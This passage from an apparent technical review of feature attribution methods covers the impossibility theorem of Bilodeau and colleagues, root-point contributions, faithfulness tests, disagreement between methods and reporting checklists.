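*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines when a user can infer from contributions how the score would respond to a change. Its theorem covers methods with two properties.

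- *Completeness*: conservation, required for every model and every choice of base point. If there are many base points, the contributions add up to $f(x)$ minus their average score.
- *Linearity*: if the score is a sum of one-input functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each input receives what it would receive if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both. The theorem also assumes that the user wants to know the model's behaviour within an interval around the input's current value, and that the base point (or some of the base points) lies outside this interval. The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that are piecewise linear outside the interval and that behave, inside it, in any way the user might want to distinguish. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

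The user then has to choose between two hypotheses, for instance that the score rises or that it falls as the input increases. Let the specificity be the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, of accepting it. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second, of rejecting the first. For any decision rule based on the contributions,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1 .$$

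A coin flip that ignores the model achieves exactly 1.

Two scores of a single input are enough to see why. One is $f(x) = x$. The other is

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{for } x \leq 0.5 \\ 3x - 1 & \text{for } 0.5 < x \leq 0.75 \\ 2 - x & \text{for } 0.75 < x \leq 1.25 \\ 0.75 & \text{for } x > 1.25. \end{cases}$$

Both $f$ and $h$ are 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so with a base point of zero, completeness requires a contribution of 1 for both. But a small increase from $x = 1$ raises $f$ and lowers $h$. The same pair can occur among models with many inputs, because a model may depend on one input and ignore the rest. Linearity and completeness together then fix that input's contribution at 1 again.

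This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often contributions mislead about real models. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested small trained networks on five tabular and three image data sets. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the score, and whether the score was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, where each test changed a single pixel, every method was close to guessing.

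The theorem limits what a user can infer from the two properties, but a method can have both without contradiction, as integrated gradients does. Sarpong and Commey's survey describes the theorem too loosely, as proof that no method can have all of a short list of desirable properties and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

There are several exceptions to this. If the user knows that the model is linear, the contributions and deviations reveal its weights. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. (Bilodeau and colleagues' proposition sets one threshold for "small enough" across a whole class of models. This cannot hold for a rich class, because a score can be flat at the input and steep just beyond it, so the threshold has to depend on the model.) A user can also always change the input and run the model again.

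### Whether root-point contributions meet the premises

Root-point contributions do not fit the definition used by Bilodeau and colleagues, which fixes the base point before the model varies, because a root point depends on the model. They also fail both premises, completeness and linearity. Completeness fails for most nonlinear scores because the linear approximation leaves a remainder. Linearity fails even for $x_1 + x_2$. At $(3, 1)$, the nearest root of this model is $(1, -1)$, so each input contributes 2, but if the model were $x_1$ alone, the root would be at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1$ would contribute 3.

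The scores $f$ and $h$ have the same nearest root to $x = 1$, at zero, and the same slope there. Both expansions give a contribution of 1 with no remainder, so even when contributions add up exactly to the score, they do not show whether the score rises or falls at the input. Their sign does not show this either, because contributions from the nearest root of a positive score are never negative.

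If the root lies in the same linear region as the input, the slope is the same at both points, and dividing the contribution by the deviation gives that slope, provided the deviation is not zero. This is impossible for $h$ at $x = 1$, because the linear region around that input runs from 0.75 to 1.25 and contains no root.

Gradient times input can be divided by the input's value in the same way. In ReLU networks without biases, it satisfies both of the theorem's premises, with zero as the base point. The theorem still does not apply, because it requires a richer class of models. With one input, the output of such a network is a straight line on each side of zero, so the network cannot compute $h$.

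### What the tests presuppose

Real models come without a list of correct contributions, so researchers test explanations indirectly. Sarpong and Commey review the main tests.

| Test | Procedure | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Remove or add inputs in order of contribution and record the score | A replacement value that represents absence, and sensible model behaviour on the altered inputs |
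| Removal with retraining | Remove the top-ranked inputs from the data, train a new model and record its loss of accuracy | That the new model relies on the same inputs as the old one |
| Infidelity | Compare the change predicted by the explanation with the actual change under random perturbations | That these perturbations are the relevant ones |
| Randomisation | Randomise the weights, or train on shuffled labels, and check that the explanation changes | That a different model should have a different explanation |
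| Planted shortcut | Plant a telltale word in the training texts, confirm that the model uses it and check its rank | That real shortcuts resemble the planted one |

Infidelity has a precise definition. For an explanation $\phi$ and a random perturbation $I$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The infidelity test favours slopes when the noise $I$ has independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1. In the two-sensor example, the weights $(1, -1)$ then have an infidelity of 0. The contributions from the zero base point, 3 and −2, have an infidelity of 5, although they add up to the score exactly. The contributions 1 and 0 have an infidelity of 1.

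The contributions 3 and −2 do best on a deletion test that sets inputs to zero, because they are exactly the drops in score when one input at a time is set to zero. The contributions 1 and 0 do best on a test that counts only the signal sensor as correct. Even though the model is linear and fully understood, each of the three tests has a different winner, so a good result on one test supports only claims about what that test measures.

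The last of these preferences matters for benchmarks with planted answers. Gjølbye and colleagues use XAI-TRIS, a set of 64 by 64 pixel images in which shapes made of four blocks determine the class against a noisy background. The benchmark treats only the shapes' pixels as correct. If the noise is smooth, a network can also use background pixels to estimate and cancel the noise on the shape, but the benchmark counts any credit given to those pixels as an error. PatternLocal consistently did better than the other methods, after extensive tuning. This is good evidence that PatternLocal finds pixels related to the class, but weaker evidence that it shows what the network uses. The planted-shortcut test on text is a better test of that, because it checks that the model relies on the shortcut.

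Passing the randomisation test is a minimum requirement for an explanation method. Guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient at each ReLU, fails the test, as do propagation rules that are insensitive to later layers. Passing does not show that a method explains the model's decision, because a program that seeded a random number generator with the model's weights and returned the noise would also pass.

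The tests also give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures of faithfulness correlated only weakly, so a method ranked highest by one was often ranked lowest by another.

### When methods disagree

The comparison of six methods mentioned earlier found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. This result is hard to interpret for the same reason. Some of the methods measure slopes and others measure contributions, so they would differ even on the two-sensor model. A single method can also give conflicting explanations. Sarpong and Commey, citing Sturmfels and colleagues, report that moving the base point of integrated gradients from zero to the average input can reverse the sign of the contribution for most features.

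They propose a sequence of checks before anyone calls a disagreement substantive. Both methods should explain the same output over the same features, with the same base point and the same way of representing an absent input. Each method's result should also agree with that of a more accurate run. Any remaining disagreement may reflect something about the model. Few published comparisons seem likely to pass these checks, so the low correlations are better evidence of unstated choices than of unreliable arithmetic.

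Some disagreement between explanations comes from differences between the models. Models that agree on all realistic data can give different weights to two inputs that are always equal, so faithful explanations may rank those inputs in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) generalizes this in a theorem that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are collinear. It proposes averaging over many trained models, which is reasonable for learning about the data, but a bank that has to explain a decision must explain the one model it used.

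### Screening, intervention and reporting

The best defence of contributions is that they take little compute and users can check them. As with attribution patching, users can screen the inputs by contribution and then change the highest-ranked ones directly. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for how many model runs such a check needs. If the score never changes faster than its input, and the user wants to detect an effect of 0.01 from changes of up to 0.05, the formula gives a 92% probability of detecting it with five runs for a single feature. At five runs each, checking 784 pixels one at a time would take about 3,900 runs, and checking the 20 highest-ranked pixels would take 100. For ten features that may act together, they put the number of runs at roughly 20,000.

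The theorem still applies to the screen, so the screen may rank an influential input near the bottom. Checking a random sample of low-ranked inputs as well would give some idea of how often this happens. The measured errors of attribution patching in language models vary widely between models and tasks, which is a reason to repeat the check for each new model. Intervention shows only whether the score would change, not whether an input carries information about the class. The latter depends on the data, and for a single input, measuring its correlation with the class labels may be enough to find out, without any model.

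For published studies, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items. Three concern choices that changed the results throughout the examples above: the base point, the neighbourhood or other way of representing absence, and the path. Others cover the exact output explained, the definition of a feature, any rescaling before display, a randomisation test, and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. One of their sample entries, for integrated gradients on an image classifier, takes a few lines to specify a blurred image as the base point, a straight path with 200 steps, and an integration error below 1% relative to 2,000 steps.

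They offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and do not test whether it improves anyone's conclusions. Following it would make results reproducible, which many heatmaps are not. But the list omits the conclusion that the study means to draw. Haufe and colleagues and Bilodeau and colleagues disagree about which question matters most, but both want researchers to define their question before choosing a method. Researchers could complete all ten items for the two-sensor classifier, report contributions of 3 and −2, and still wrongly tell readers that the second sensor is evidence about the class.
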